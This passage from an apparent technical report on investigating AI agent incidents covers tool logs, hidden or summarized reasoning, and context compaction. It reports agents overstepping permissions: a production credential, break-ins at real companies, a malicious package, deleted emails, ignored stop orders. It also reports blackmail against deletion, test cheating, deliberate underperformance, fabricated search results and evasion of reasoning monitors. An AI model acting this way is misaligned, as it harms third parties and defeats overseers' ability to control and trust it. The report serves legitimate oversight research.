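The harness can more easily record a run because it already handles the text that default telemetry leaves out. Wang describes another harness, TrueFoundry's TrueForge, which organizes its records into sessions, turns and events. The events include model messages, tool responses and approvals. An approval event could be decisive in the invented run because it would show whether a person had agreed to the second migration command. An investigator should ask for any session records the harness saved as well as the telemetry.

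A trace can extend beyond the deployer's software. Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tool servers. OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions let an agent's software pass a trace identifier along with a request, so that the server's span can join the same trace. If the database in the invented run sat behind such a server, the database's owner could match the server's record of the migration to the agent's fourth step. This would require telemetry on both the agent's software and the server.

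### How much tool records add

In *BTS-AgentBench*, Kim and Lee (2026) measured how much more an investigator can learn from a failed run's records than from its final answer. They built tasks from the sensor archives of buildings and a district heating network. In one task, a simulated operator asks for an air pressure reading without giving the time. After the agent asks for the time and gives the reading, the operator changes the request, asks whether the data is good enough to report, and then asks which sensor the answer came from. A program checks every stage against values computed from the archives.

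Three models attempted each test task three times. Of 1,111 scored runs, 216 failed. In 123 of those, the final answer passed the check applied to it. The full records showed at least one failure other than the final answer in 202 of the 216 failed runs (93.5%), and in the other 14 only the final answer failed.

In one failed run, the agent ranked sensors for March and then, after the operator changed the request, for February. It then checked the data quality of March's top sensor instead of February's. The final answer passed, but the mistake was visible in the sensor identifier that the agent gave to its tool. Default OpenTelemetry spans would have shown only that the quality tool ran without an error, because they leave out tool arguments unless someone opts in to recording them.

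Kim and Lee also measured how often each kind of record contained particular details. For 1,103 quality checks, the exact sensor identifier appeared in 106 final answers, 402 complete dialogues and all of the tool records. The exact start and end of the period checked never appeared in the dialogue. These counts include only literal matches, so they underestimate what a person could work out from a phrase such as "the pressure sensor in Zone 005". They still suggest that an agent's messages are a poor substitute for its tool arguments.

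The 93.5% figure partly follows from how the benchmark works. A run fails if it misses any required stage, so a failed run with a correct final answer must have gone wrong somewhere else. The extra records also include the agent's earlier answers to the operator, so the figure doesn't isolate the value of tool records. Many of the failures may also have been minor. Two reviewers read a sample of runs and both accepted the answers in 30 of 31 failures, although they were judging the answers and not whether the agent had completed every stage.

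A benchmark like this can't show whether an agent misbehaved knowingly. Its tools could only read data, and its tasks did not test whether agents would violate a restriction to finish. Some agents left out a required follow-up, but the evaluator records the same failure whether an agent overlooked the step or decided to skip it. The program that wrote the task also chose which sensor was correct, whereas after a real incident someone has to establish which database the agent was allowed to use.

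Tool arguments are therefore most useful for finding the step at which a run went wrong. In the invented run, that is the fourth step, when the agent used the second credential. Both explanations include this step, so the arguments don't show which one is correct.

### Reasoning and permissions in research logs

Researchers have built logging systems that record more than the default spans. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of how to record, organize and analyze agent logs, and compares logging systems by where they observe a run, what they record and how they capture it. The survey covers research published between 2024 and August 2026, so it doesn't show how common these practices are in companies.

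Five of its criteria concern what the systems record: the context of the run, inputs and results, metadata such as times and costs, reasoning, and permissions. A log counts as recording reasoning only if it explicitly contains something like a plan or a rationale, not just a list of actions. To count as recording permissions, it must include the information that determined whether an action was allowed, not just the agent's identity.

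Wang and colleagues find that the systems commonly record context, inputs, results and metadata, while fewer record reasoning or permissions. They attribute the difference to how easily software can observe each kind of information. Software can often capture a tool call and its output directly, but it can record reasoning only if the agent exposes it. Recording permissions also requires someone to link each one to the action it covers.

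Some systems do record an agent's reasoning. AgentTrace adds recording code around the agent's functions and saves its reasoning along with arguments and returned values. A system by Vispute and colleagues records intent, observation, inference, evidence and changes of plan separately for each step. In the invented run, an intent such as "use the staging credential" would suggest a careless error, while "use production because staging is read-only" would suggest that the agent knowingly overreached. If the agent writes these entries itself, though, they are only its own account of its reasoning.

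Permission records could show what an agent was authorized to do. Mishra and colleagues place a gateway between agents and outside tools and link each action to the authority under which the agent took it. A similar record in the invented run could show that the company had given the agent only the read-only credential. That would establish that the agent exceeded its permissions, but not that it knew it had.

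Most of the systems build logging into the agent's own software, while a smaller group monitors the agent from outside. AgentSight, for example, monitors encrypted model traffic and operating system activity without changing the agent. External monitoring can catch activity that the agent's software doesn't report, but often can't link it to the step that caused it. Wang and colleagues found only a few systems that combine the two approaches. These are the most useful to an investigator, who can check one record against the other.

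Other tools are meant to fill in missing reasoning afterward. Watson, for example, uses an agent's inputs and outputs to infer what it might have been thinking. Wang and colleagues stress that the original agent never wrote this inferred text. For the invented run, Watson could produce a plausible thought for either explanation, since the same commands fit both. An investigator could use such a thought as a hypothesis to test, but it isn't evidence that the agent registered the ban.

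## Reasoning traces that are hidden, summarized or unreliable

The agent in the invented run may well have written some reasoning before it used the second credential. If the company uses a model hosted by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, its logs will contain a summary, an encrypted block or an empty field in place of that text, depending on the provider, the model and the settings.

### What the three providers return

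OpenAI's API, the interface through which companies send requests to a model, does not return the text of the model's reasoning. A model can still use its earlier reasoning at the next step. If a customer lets OpenAI store responses, the customer only has to refer to the previous one. Otherwise, OpenAI attaches an encrypted copy of the reasoning to each response, and the customer sends it back. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers still had to request the encrypted copy in June 2026, so older logs may not contain it. Customers could also request a summary at that time, but for the latest models they might first have to verify their organization.

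Anthropic sends an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with every thinking block. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting returns the raw text. Customers can choose a summary or an empty field. The summary is the default on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, but the empty field is the default on Opus 4.7 and nearly every model since. A company that upgrades its model without changing its settings can therefore lose its only readable record of the agent's reasoning.

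Google takes a similar approach. As of May 2026, its *Gemini thinking* describes both an encrypted signature that accompanies every thought and a summary that customers have to turn on. Even then, the summary can be empty, for example when the model reasoned very little.

| Provider | Raw reasoning | Summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not for hosted models | On request | When OpenAI does not store the response |
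| Anthropic | No | On request for newer models, by default for older ones | With every thinking block |
| Google | No | On request, sometimes empty | With every thought |

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which discusses the older models o3 and o4-mini, gives "safety" as the reason for withholding the raw reasoning. Google describes its summaries as a source of insight into the model's reasoning and doesn't explain why it withholds the rest. Anthropic mentions "preventing misuse", and recommends the empty field for applications that don't show reasoning to users because the answer starts arriving sooner. Users could try to get around the restriction by asking a model to repeat its internal reasoning in the answer, but on several recent models Anthropic may refuse such a request, and it labels the refusal "reasoning extraction".

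A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep everything the model generates, including its reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss models produce readable reasoning, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says its hosted models won't offer it for now. This access may be one reason so many forensic experiments use Kimi and DeepSeek models, whose weights are also public.

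Summaries can also be missing when a customer has requested them. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports that Codex stopped delivering them on July 9, 2026, and that saved session logs contained an empty placeholder instead. The same user still received summaries through the paid API. In an earlier thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply describes missing summaries as a known behavior of o3, particularly when the request includes tools. Agents use tools constantly, so their runs would have been especially prone to this gap. Both sources are forum posts about particular products, but they are a good reason to check that logs contain summaries before an incident occurs.

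Deployers can store the encrypted blocks but can't read them, and can reuse them as input only under certain conditions. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, a signature works only with the same conversation history, model and cloud project. If anything doesn't match, the service generally leaves the earlier reasoning out of the model's context without reporting an error. On Anthropic's newest models, a request can fail if someone has edited the instructions, the tools or a message before the block. An investigator who wants to change one line of the instructions to see how the agent responds would have to give up the original reasoning after that line.

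Some recent Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, telling the user what they just found and what they will do next. When a customer asks Anthropic for summaries of the reasoning, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as the summaries, with nothing to distinguish them. An investigator could therefore mistake a note to the user for a private thought. This matters most for concealment, where the question is whether the agent told its user something different from what it was thinking.

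### What a summary can leave out

Anthropic has a second model summarize the reasoning, and says the summary keeps the key ideas. In a coding task, those ideas are mostly about code. A passing doubt about a credential might take up ten words out of several thousand. The summary may omit it, because the second model has no information about which words will matter most to a later investigator.

The table shows how this could affect the invented run. All of the sentences are invented.

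| Test | Sentence in the raw trace | What a fair summary might keep |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Did the agent register the limit? | "release_db might be production, and I'm not supposed to touch that." | "Found a credential that may allow writing." |
| 3. Did it foresee the effect? | "If the live service still uses the old column name, this will break it." | "Applying the migration." |
| 4. Did it weigh permitted alternatives? | "I could ask for a staging credential, but that would hold up the release." | "Deciding how to complete the migration." |
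| 6. Did it conceal anything? | "No need to mention where the credential came from." | "Preparing the final report." |

None of these summaries is false, and each would be good enough for an engineer who wants to follow the agent's progress. But together they leave out nearly everything that suggests the agent knew it was overstepping its authority.

A summary can also change how sure the agent sounds. If the agent reasoned that a credential "might be production", the summary could read "identified the production credential", which turns a suspicion into knowledge, or "identified the release credential", which removes the suspicion. The original wording suggests recklessness, the first summary suggests knowing overreach, and the second suggests careless error, so an investigator should be reluctant to base a diagnosis on a summary's exact wording.

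The token count gives a rough idea of how much is missing. In one of OpenAI's example responses, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. If the software company has a forty-word summary of a step for which the agent used 3,000 reasoning tokens, it knows that most of the text is missing. If the agent used only sixty, there was little room for a long deliberation about production.

### How far to trust the raw trace

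The model developer may be able to read reasoning that the deployer can't, but an investigator who reads the full text may still not learn what drove the action. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. Ezell and colleagues, citing work from 2023, warn that reasoning isn't always faithful.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models' reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently made the difference, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

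These models are old now, and a hint in a quiz is different from a ban in an agent's instructions. A model can use a hinted answer without writing out its reasoning, whereas getting around a read-only database takes several steps that the agent probably has to plan in words. Still, the experiments show that a model can use a piece of information and leave it out of its reasoning, even when nobody has given it a reason to hide anything.

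Other researchers have tested whether someone who reads the reasoning can catch misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks, and it learned to cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. They then had a weaker model monitor it. The monitor caught 95% of instances of the two most common cheats when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions and outputs.

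That gap is a useful estimate of how much an investigator loses without the reasoning, but it probably understates the loss in a case like the invented run. The monitor had to decide whether the model had cheated, and a program that skips its own tests is suspicious regardless of what the model was thinking. An investigator of the invented run already knows what the agent did and wants to know whether it understood what it was doing, which is much harder to judge from commands alone.

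In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, measured how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior, which they call monitorability. They used 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some of these, they changed the prompt in a way that affected the model's behavior and checked whether the monitor could detect the influence. Monitors generally did better when they had access to the reasoning than when they had only actions and outputs, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

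These results may overstate how well current models can be monitored. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Models can also learn to evade monitors that read their reasoning, and Ezell and colleagues point out that developers can accidentally cause this by penalizing suspicious thoughts during training.

A reason that appears in the trace may also have had little to do with the action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes experiments in which models blackmail people who threaten to delete them. Some of the models write that they want to survive, but Macar and colleagues found that these sentences had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed anyone. A line in the prompt mattered much more. It told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and when Hopman and colleagues removed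 it, the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%.

### Acknowledgment and silence

Most of this evidence concerns why a model acted. A written statement is much more reliable on the narrower question of whether the model knew about a limit. Suppose the agent in the invented run writes "release_db is production, which is off limits, but the tests need it". The tests may not be its real motive, but it could hardly have written that sentence without connecting the credential with the ban.

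Silence is harder to interpret. The agent may not have noticed the limit, or it may have noticed and not written it down. It may also have written it down in a passage that the summary dropped. The likelihood ratios from the earlier calculation show how much difference this makes. Let *k* be the share of knowing cases in which the trace contains an explicit acknowledgment, one that links the ban to this particular credential, and let *c* be the share of careless cases in which it does. Then:

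likelihood ratio of an acknowledgment = *k* / *c*

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − *k*) / (1 − *c*)

An agent that makes a careless error should almost never write such a sentence, so suppose that *c* is 1%. The earlier example used 5% because it also counted agents that merely mentioned the ban. The numbers are again invented, and the prior odds are still one knowing case for every four careless ones.

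| Knowing cases with an explicit acknowledgment (*k*) | Odds of knowing overreach after an acknowledgment | Odds after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5:1 | about 1:40 |
| 60% | 15:1 | about 1:10 |
| 25% | about 6:1 | about 1:5 |
| 10% | 2.5:1 | about 1:4.4 |

If knowing agents nearly always write down what they know, silence almost rules out knowing overreach. If only a quarter of them do, silence barely changes the odds, while an acknowledgment still makes knowing overreach about six times as likely as careless error. Summaries also make silence less informative. A summary that drops half of all acknowledgments, from knowing and careless cases alike, lowers a *k* of 60% to 30%. Any acknowledgment that remains is as strong evidence as before, but silence is now very weak evidence.

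When a reasoning trace doesn't mention a rule the model broke, an investigator can sometimes find out why through a further experiment. The warning-shot post describes a task in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve another model's instructions for solving math problems. It often cheated by writing the practice problems into the instructions. When the researchers made it note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They concluded that it had been using poor judgment rather than deliberately gaming the score. The model apparently hadn't been thinking about the rule, but reading the original trace wasn't enough to show this.

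An acknowledgment can also mislead, most obviously when it is conditional. An agent may write that an action would be wrong if the target were real, then persuade itself that the target isn't real.

### Six runs that reached real organizations

Claude Mythos 5 did almost exactly that in one of the hacking exercises that reached real companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports what the models wrote as well as what they did. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model broke into a real organization's systems. The six runs involved three organizations and three models.

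In each run, the model had to find secret text hidden on another machine. Anthropic's prompt wrongly described the environment as a sealed simulation and set no limits on where the model could look.

| Runs | What the model did | What it wrote about the target | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, two runs | Broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognized that the company was real, then reasoned that it must be part of the exercise | Continued |
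| Claude Opus 4.7, two runs | The same | Recognized that the company was real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Published a malicious software package in a public registry | Saw that this would be an attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it wasn't | Continued |
| Internal research model, one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Assumed a simulation, then concluded that the target was real | Stopped |

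Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found the real company's website instead. It used basic techniques to collect credentials and get into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. According to Anthropic, models that recognized a real system and kept going assumed it was part of the challenge. But Anthropic describes this reasoning in only two of the four runs, and the published account doesn't make clear what evidence supports the explanation for the other two.

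Mythos 5 found setup instructions for a fictional company's developers that called for a nonexistent package, and it decided to publish a malicious package under that name. Early in the run, it wrote that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it then concluded that the environment was staged, because it didn't recognize the authorities that had issued the security certificates on its connections and the systems gave the year as 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. When automated scanners began to install it, Mythos 5 took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

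If Anthropic had logged only the models' actions, nobody could separate the two Opus 4.7 runs in which the model decided that the company was part of the exercise from the other two, in which Anthropic reports no such step. Nor could anyone tell that the model had recognized a real company. The logs would record it looking for a target, finding one with the right name and breaking into it, and a model with no suspicion would have done the same.

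To an investigator who saw only the models' actions, Mythos 5 would probably look the guiltiest. To publish its package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found an email provider that didn't require one. Anthropic comments that a human participant would likely have realized by then that the package was going to a real registry. The investigator could easily conclude that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems and that Opus 4.7 had confused two companies with the same name. But according to what the models wrote, Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real, while Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation.

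The internal research model stopped after realizing that the machine it had broken into was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. If its reasoning were missing from the log, the model would still stand out because it stopped, but an investigator would have to consider whether it had lost access, run out of time or given up.

If Anthropic had also logged tool outputs, an investigator could at least find where signs of a real company appeared and see whether the model carried on. This would settle the first test, whether the evidence was in view, but not the second, because Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both carried on after such signs and only their reasoning shows that they drew different conclusions.

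Reading the reasoning doesn't answer every question either. A model can recognize that a company is real without recognizing that it is off limits, particularly when the prompt set no limits on the search. Mythos 5 may also have believed it was in a simulation because that belief let it finish the task, which would fit Anthropic's later judgment that its reasoning was biased. But Anthropic could examine the belief only because the model had written down its reasons, which a record of actions alone would not have included. Those reasons were a certificate from an unfamiliar authority and a date later than expected, and a reader can see that they are poor evidence of a simulation.

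Anthropic could read all of this because it was both the developer and the tester. It promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript, from the Mythos 5 run, and withheld the others to protect the affected organizations. A deployer using Mythos 5 through the API with default settings would have received thinking blocks with no readable text. On Opus 4.7, thinking is off by default, and a deployer who turned it on would also have had to request summaries.

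### Why investigators need readable reasoning

Providers that don't want to release raw reasoning could instead offer a monitor that reads it and answers questions about it, such as whether the agent had mentioned production before it ran the migration. Some researchers go further and argue that it doesn't matter if reasoning becomes unreadable to humans, as long as a monitor can still use it to predict what people need to know.

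*If we had a misalignment warning shot* rejects this, in a passage that comes mostly from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Even if the monitor answered every yes-or-no question correctly, investigators would still have to think of the questions, and they get many of their ideas from reading the reasoning.

The post's own cases make this quite convincing. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers planted false, defamatory articles about Anthropic in its searches. Claude had taken the articles for a prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads) and had learned in training to ignore such attacks. An investigator would naturally have asked instead whether it was trying to deceive the user or protect the company. DeepSeek R1 scored badly on purpose in a math test after it read a document about what would happen if it scored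 too well. It often took that document as an instruction to underperform. Someone who asked only whether R1 had done badly on purpose would have correctly learned that it had, but misunderstood why.

Reading a reasoning trace can also suggest which experiment to run. Kimi K2 Thinking, which bypassed the code check in 13% of runs, often wrote remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggested laziness. To test whether the model instead mistakenly believed it shouldn't fix the errors, the researchers asked it about the situation in the third person. It never recommended leaving the errors alone, which counted against a misunderstanding. The remarks didn't prove anything by themselves, but without them the researchers might have pursued a different hypothesis.

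According to the post, researchers will need other ways to generate hypotheses if reasoning becomes less transparent. They could have another model generate thousands of questions for the monitor, and some would probably come close to the truth, but the list would still be limited to the possibilities that model can generate. They could also rerun the agent with parts of its context changed to see which parts matter. This works without readable reasoning, but only if the incident is reproducible. Assuming a perfect monitor is also generous, because the monitors in Baker and colleagues' experiment missed some of the cheating even when they could read the reasoning.

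For the invented run, a monitor would be more useful than the argument might suggest, because the company already has two explanations and could ask the monitor, "Did the agent connect release_db with production before step 4?" If the answer were yes, the company would have most of what it needs to diagnose knowing overreach. A no would rule out that diagnosis only if the monitor were reliable and the agent had written down what it noticed. It would also leave open explanations that nobody had thought to ask about. For example, the agent might have read an old project note saying that the company had retired the release database. If the agent mentioned the note in its reasoning, an investigator with the text could find it there, but one who could only ask questions would first have to guess that the note existed.

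## Reconstructing what the agent had in its context

Even if an investigator found that old project note in the log, the agent might no longer have had it in its context when it ran the migration. A log can contain every message of a long run while the model works from a shortened version that the harness rebuilds before each call. To find out whether the ban was still in the context, an investigator needs the input to the call that led to the migration.

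### How the harness builds each input

Besides the instructions, tool definitions and conversation so far, the harness may include memory in the input, which consists of notes it stores outside the conversation. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes short-term memory, which usually goes straight into the prompt, from long-term memory, which the system searches for entries similar to the current query. A ban stored in long-term memory may never reach the model if the search doesn't match it to the task.

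All of this has to fit into the context window, the largest input the model accepts. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, calculates how much of the window is left for the history and other material:

effective budget = context window − fixed overhead − space reserved for the answer

The fixed overhead consists of the system text, the tool definitions and the latest request. If these take up 20,000 tokens of a 128,000-token window and the harness reserves 8,000 for the answer, 100,000 remain for everything else. Once the history outgrows that space, the harness has to cut something, and the user's first instructions are among the oldest text in it.

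Text can be removed from an agent's context without any change to the saved transcript. According to OpenClaw Playbook, a third-party guide, the open-source agent OpenClaw shortens its context through compaction, which adds a summary to the saved transcript, and pruning, which removes old tool results from the next request but leaves the transcript unchanged. After pruning, an investigator could read a configuration file in the transcript that the model no longer had in its context. The provider may also edit the input. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that Anthropic's API can clear old tool results on its own servers. In that case, even the harness's copy of the request may contain text that the model never received.

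### Ways to lose a limit

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever a compaction summary omits no longer reaches the model. A summary can also keep a limit but distort it. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes eviction, in which a rule disappears, from weakening, in which it comes to permit something it used to forbid, and misbinding, in which it applies to the wrong object. In the invented run, a summary might omit the ban on production, soften it to "prefer staging", or list the wrong database as off limits.

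Tool outputs can disappear from the context while the calls that produced them remain. One pruning method that Salle and colleagues tested keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output and replaces older results with a placeholder. The tool's name and arguments stay, so the context still shows, for example, that the model opened a configuration file, but not what the file contained. A harness may also cut off the end of a long output before the model reads it.

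Memory can change during a run. OpenClaw can have the model write notes to disk just before compaction, in a turn the user doesn't see. If an agent overwrites a file of standing rules, an investigator who opens the file later will find only the new version.

An agent can also hand part of its work to a sub-agent, which starts with a fresh context. Suppose the main agent in the invented run told a sub-agent to apply the migration with the "release_db" credential but didn't pass on the ban. The ban would be in the main agent's transcript but not in the context of the sub-agent that ran the command. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording delegation, the intermediate states of sub-agents, and everything an agent reads from or writes to memory. These records are meant mainly for tracing attacks, but they would also show whether the main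 agent failed to pass on a limit.

### How often summaries drop limits

Salle and colleagues measured how often summaries of an agent's context leave out rules on ProgramBench, a test in which the agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it can't read. The first message forbids copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the models were explicitly prompted to include constraints. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule doesn't come back. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never all three, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 and omitted all three in 80% of summaries.

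The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions and identified 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave out or leave alone, which would include a ban on touching production.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses. The compaction methods they tested kept only 17% of constraints on average. The researchers mostly used open-weight models and built many of their 100,000-token histories by joining separate conversations, which may have made a single instruction easier to lose. But even when the constraints came from real GitHub issues and each history came from one continuous coding run, no method kept more than 28.6%. Because the estimates differ so much, an investigator has to read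 the actual summary to see which instructions it kept.

Losing a rule doesn't always change what an agent does. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then asked for the forbidden action in a simulated environment. No model broke a rule while it was fully visible, but after one compaction, models broke rules in 30% of episodes. In a larger set, which included deliberate attempts to get the rules removed, agents broke 38% of the rules missing from the summary and none of those that survived. Santos-Grueiro got no unsafe proposals in 90 trials of a different set-up, and concludes that a missing policy alone doesn't establish unsafe behavior.

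In Chen's experiments, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but it raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user and by 45 when it was in memory. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not destroying production data, by only 6. An agent that has lost the company's ban may therefore still recognize that changing a live database is dangerous.

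In small samples, Chen also found that rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek. A log should therefore record which model wrote each summary.

A summary that omits the ban does not necessarily clear the agent, because agents often write their own summaries. Cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, and Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it. If the agent in the invented run had used the second credential before a compaction, the ban's absence from the summary would be no evidence of what the agent knew when it used the credential.

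### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported on X that the agent OpenClaw had started deleting her email without permission. In her account, reproduced by Willison (2026), she had asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The routine had worked on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", she wrote.

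Yue blamed compaction, but the screenshots Willison describes don't include the compaction summary, so outsiders can't check whether it left out her instruction. The screenshots do show the agent's commands, including one to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a keep list, and Yue's attempts to stop the agent.

Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored Yue's orders to stop, which the AI Incident Database mentions in its title for the case. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m. and sent two more orders in the next two minutes. By her account, the agent had already lost her original instruction by then. But these messages may never have reached the model. PC Gamer quotes a reply telling Yue that the word "stop" would have aborted the task, and that she should repeat it if several tasks were queued. If her longer messages were waiting in a queue, they would appear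 in the chat but not in the model's context.

The Daily Star also reports that the agent later said it remembered her instruction and had violated it. Like the PocketOS confession, that statement is weak evidence of what the agent's context contained at the time. The agent then wrote a rule into its memory file requiring explicit approval before it acted, according to VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*. An investigator who opened that file the next day could wrongly conclude that the rule was already there when the agent violated the instruction.

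Wang, Zhang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. They gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and told it not to act until the user said so. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it into a summary and told the agent to continue, without authorizing any deletions. They produced 20 summaries this way and continued from each one five times. The agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions afterward. The summary lacked the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

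The experiment shows that compaction can cause the behavior Yue described, but not that it did so in her case. It also suggests that once a violation has happened, the instruction is more likely to have been lost than the average loss rate implies. Summaries lacked the instruction in 75% of all sessions but in 93% of those with deletions.

### Limits that stay in the context

In the 13 sessions where the agent deleted emails after the reminder, it had the instruction in its context. In one failure, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement, and in another, it asked for confirmation while it called the delete tool. An agent can knowingly break a company's own rule only if that rule has been in its context, but having it there doesn't prove that the model attended to it.

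Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, measured how compliance with a rule can fade while the rule stays in place. Twelve models read a policy file with eight formatting rules early in a debugging conversation of up to 25 turns. The contexts peaked at roughly 35,000 tokens, well below the limits of current leading models. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included a required incident number every time. Of the other three models with detailed data, two also broke bans significantly more often than requirements, and the third, Gemma 4 31B, obeyed almost perfectly.

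A model gains little by using a forbidden bullet point, so inattention is a more plausible explanation than knowing overreach. Gamage didn't test whether bans on dangerous actions fade at the same rate, and several of the models were old. Adding 20 definitions of cloud tools increased violations in the two models Gamage checked for this effect, so a saved input should include the tool definitions as well as the messages.

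### The invented run at its deciding step

Suppose the invented run takes 200 model calls, with one compaction between the third and fourth steps. The company needs the complete input to the call that produced the second migration command. The user's first message shows only that the user stated the ban, and the file search output shows only that the credential's label was in the agent's context earlier. The table lists some things the company might find in the complete input.

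| What the input contains | What follows |
|---|---|
| The ban, and a server name containing "prod" next to the credential | The agent could have known that it was breaking the ban; its reasoning might show whether it did |
| The ban, and the credential with only the label "release_db" | The agent had to infer which database it was using, so careless error or recklessness is more likely |
| The ban, and the credential without any label | The compaction may have removed the only clue that the credential belonged to production |
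| The credential and the server name, but no ban | The agent could have known that it was changing production, but probably not that the company had forbidden it |

The agent may have made its decision before the call that produced the command. It could have planned the migration at the third step, when both the ban and the server name were in its context, and then written a summary that kept only the plan. The agent would then look innocent from the input at the fourth step, because the ban would be missing. An investigator should also read the last input before the compaction and any reasoning recorded at that point.

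### The cost of saving inputs

The company could save a copy of every input. For 200 calls that average 100,000 tokens, at about 4 bytes a token, this takes:

200 × 100,000 × 4 bytes = 80,000,000 bytes, or 80 MB

Most of this is repetition, because each input contains nearly all of the previous one. If the context only grows, from almost nothing to 200,000 tokens, the company can save each addition once:

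200,000 × 4 bytes = 800,000 bytes, or 0.8 MB

An investigator can recover the input to call 150 by joining all the additions up to that call. Logging only the additions would reduce storage from 800 GB to 8 GB a day for a company with 10,000 such runs a day.

Saving only the additions to each input stops working after compaction, because the next input is no longer the previous one plus something new. Suppose the harness replaces 120,000 tokens with a 1,000-token summary after call 120. Joining the saved additions would give an input of more than 120,000 tokens for call 121, with the ban near the top. The model actually received a few thousand tokens. If the summary left out the ban, an investigator who relied on this reconstruction could wrongly blame the agent for ignoring a rule it no longer had.

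To prevent this, the harness has to save every summary and record which messages it replaced. In the experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, summaries averaged fewer than 1,000 tokens, so 20 of them would add only about 0.08 MB. When the harness prunes outputs, it has to record which ones it removed and before which call. It could also save a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of each full input, so that an investigator can check whether a reconstruction is exact.

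Salle and colleagues tested a harness that saved the whole context to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. On PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, the scores of the two models with large context windows changed little, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A company that wants the copies only for investigations doesn't have to tell the agent about them. It should store them where the agent can't edit them and where they will survive a reset of the agent's container.

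## Effects of tool calls that no log captures

An investigator with complete inputs can establish everything the agent received, but a tool often has effects that don't appear in the output it returns. The transcript of the invented run includes the message that the migration succeeded, but not the outage that followed. Ezell and colleagues list poor visibility into tools as a cause of incidents, for example when an agent can't read all the logs of the code it runs.

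### Six kinds of missing effect

The examples in this table are invented.

| Effect | Example | What the tool log might contain | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background process | A command starts a program that keeps running after the command returns | The command and an immediate success | Operating system's process records |
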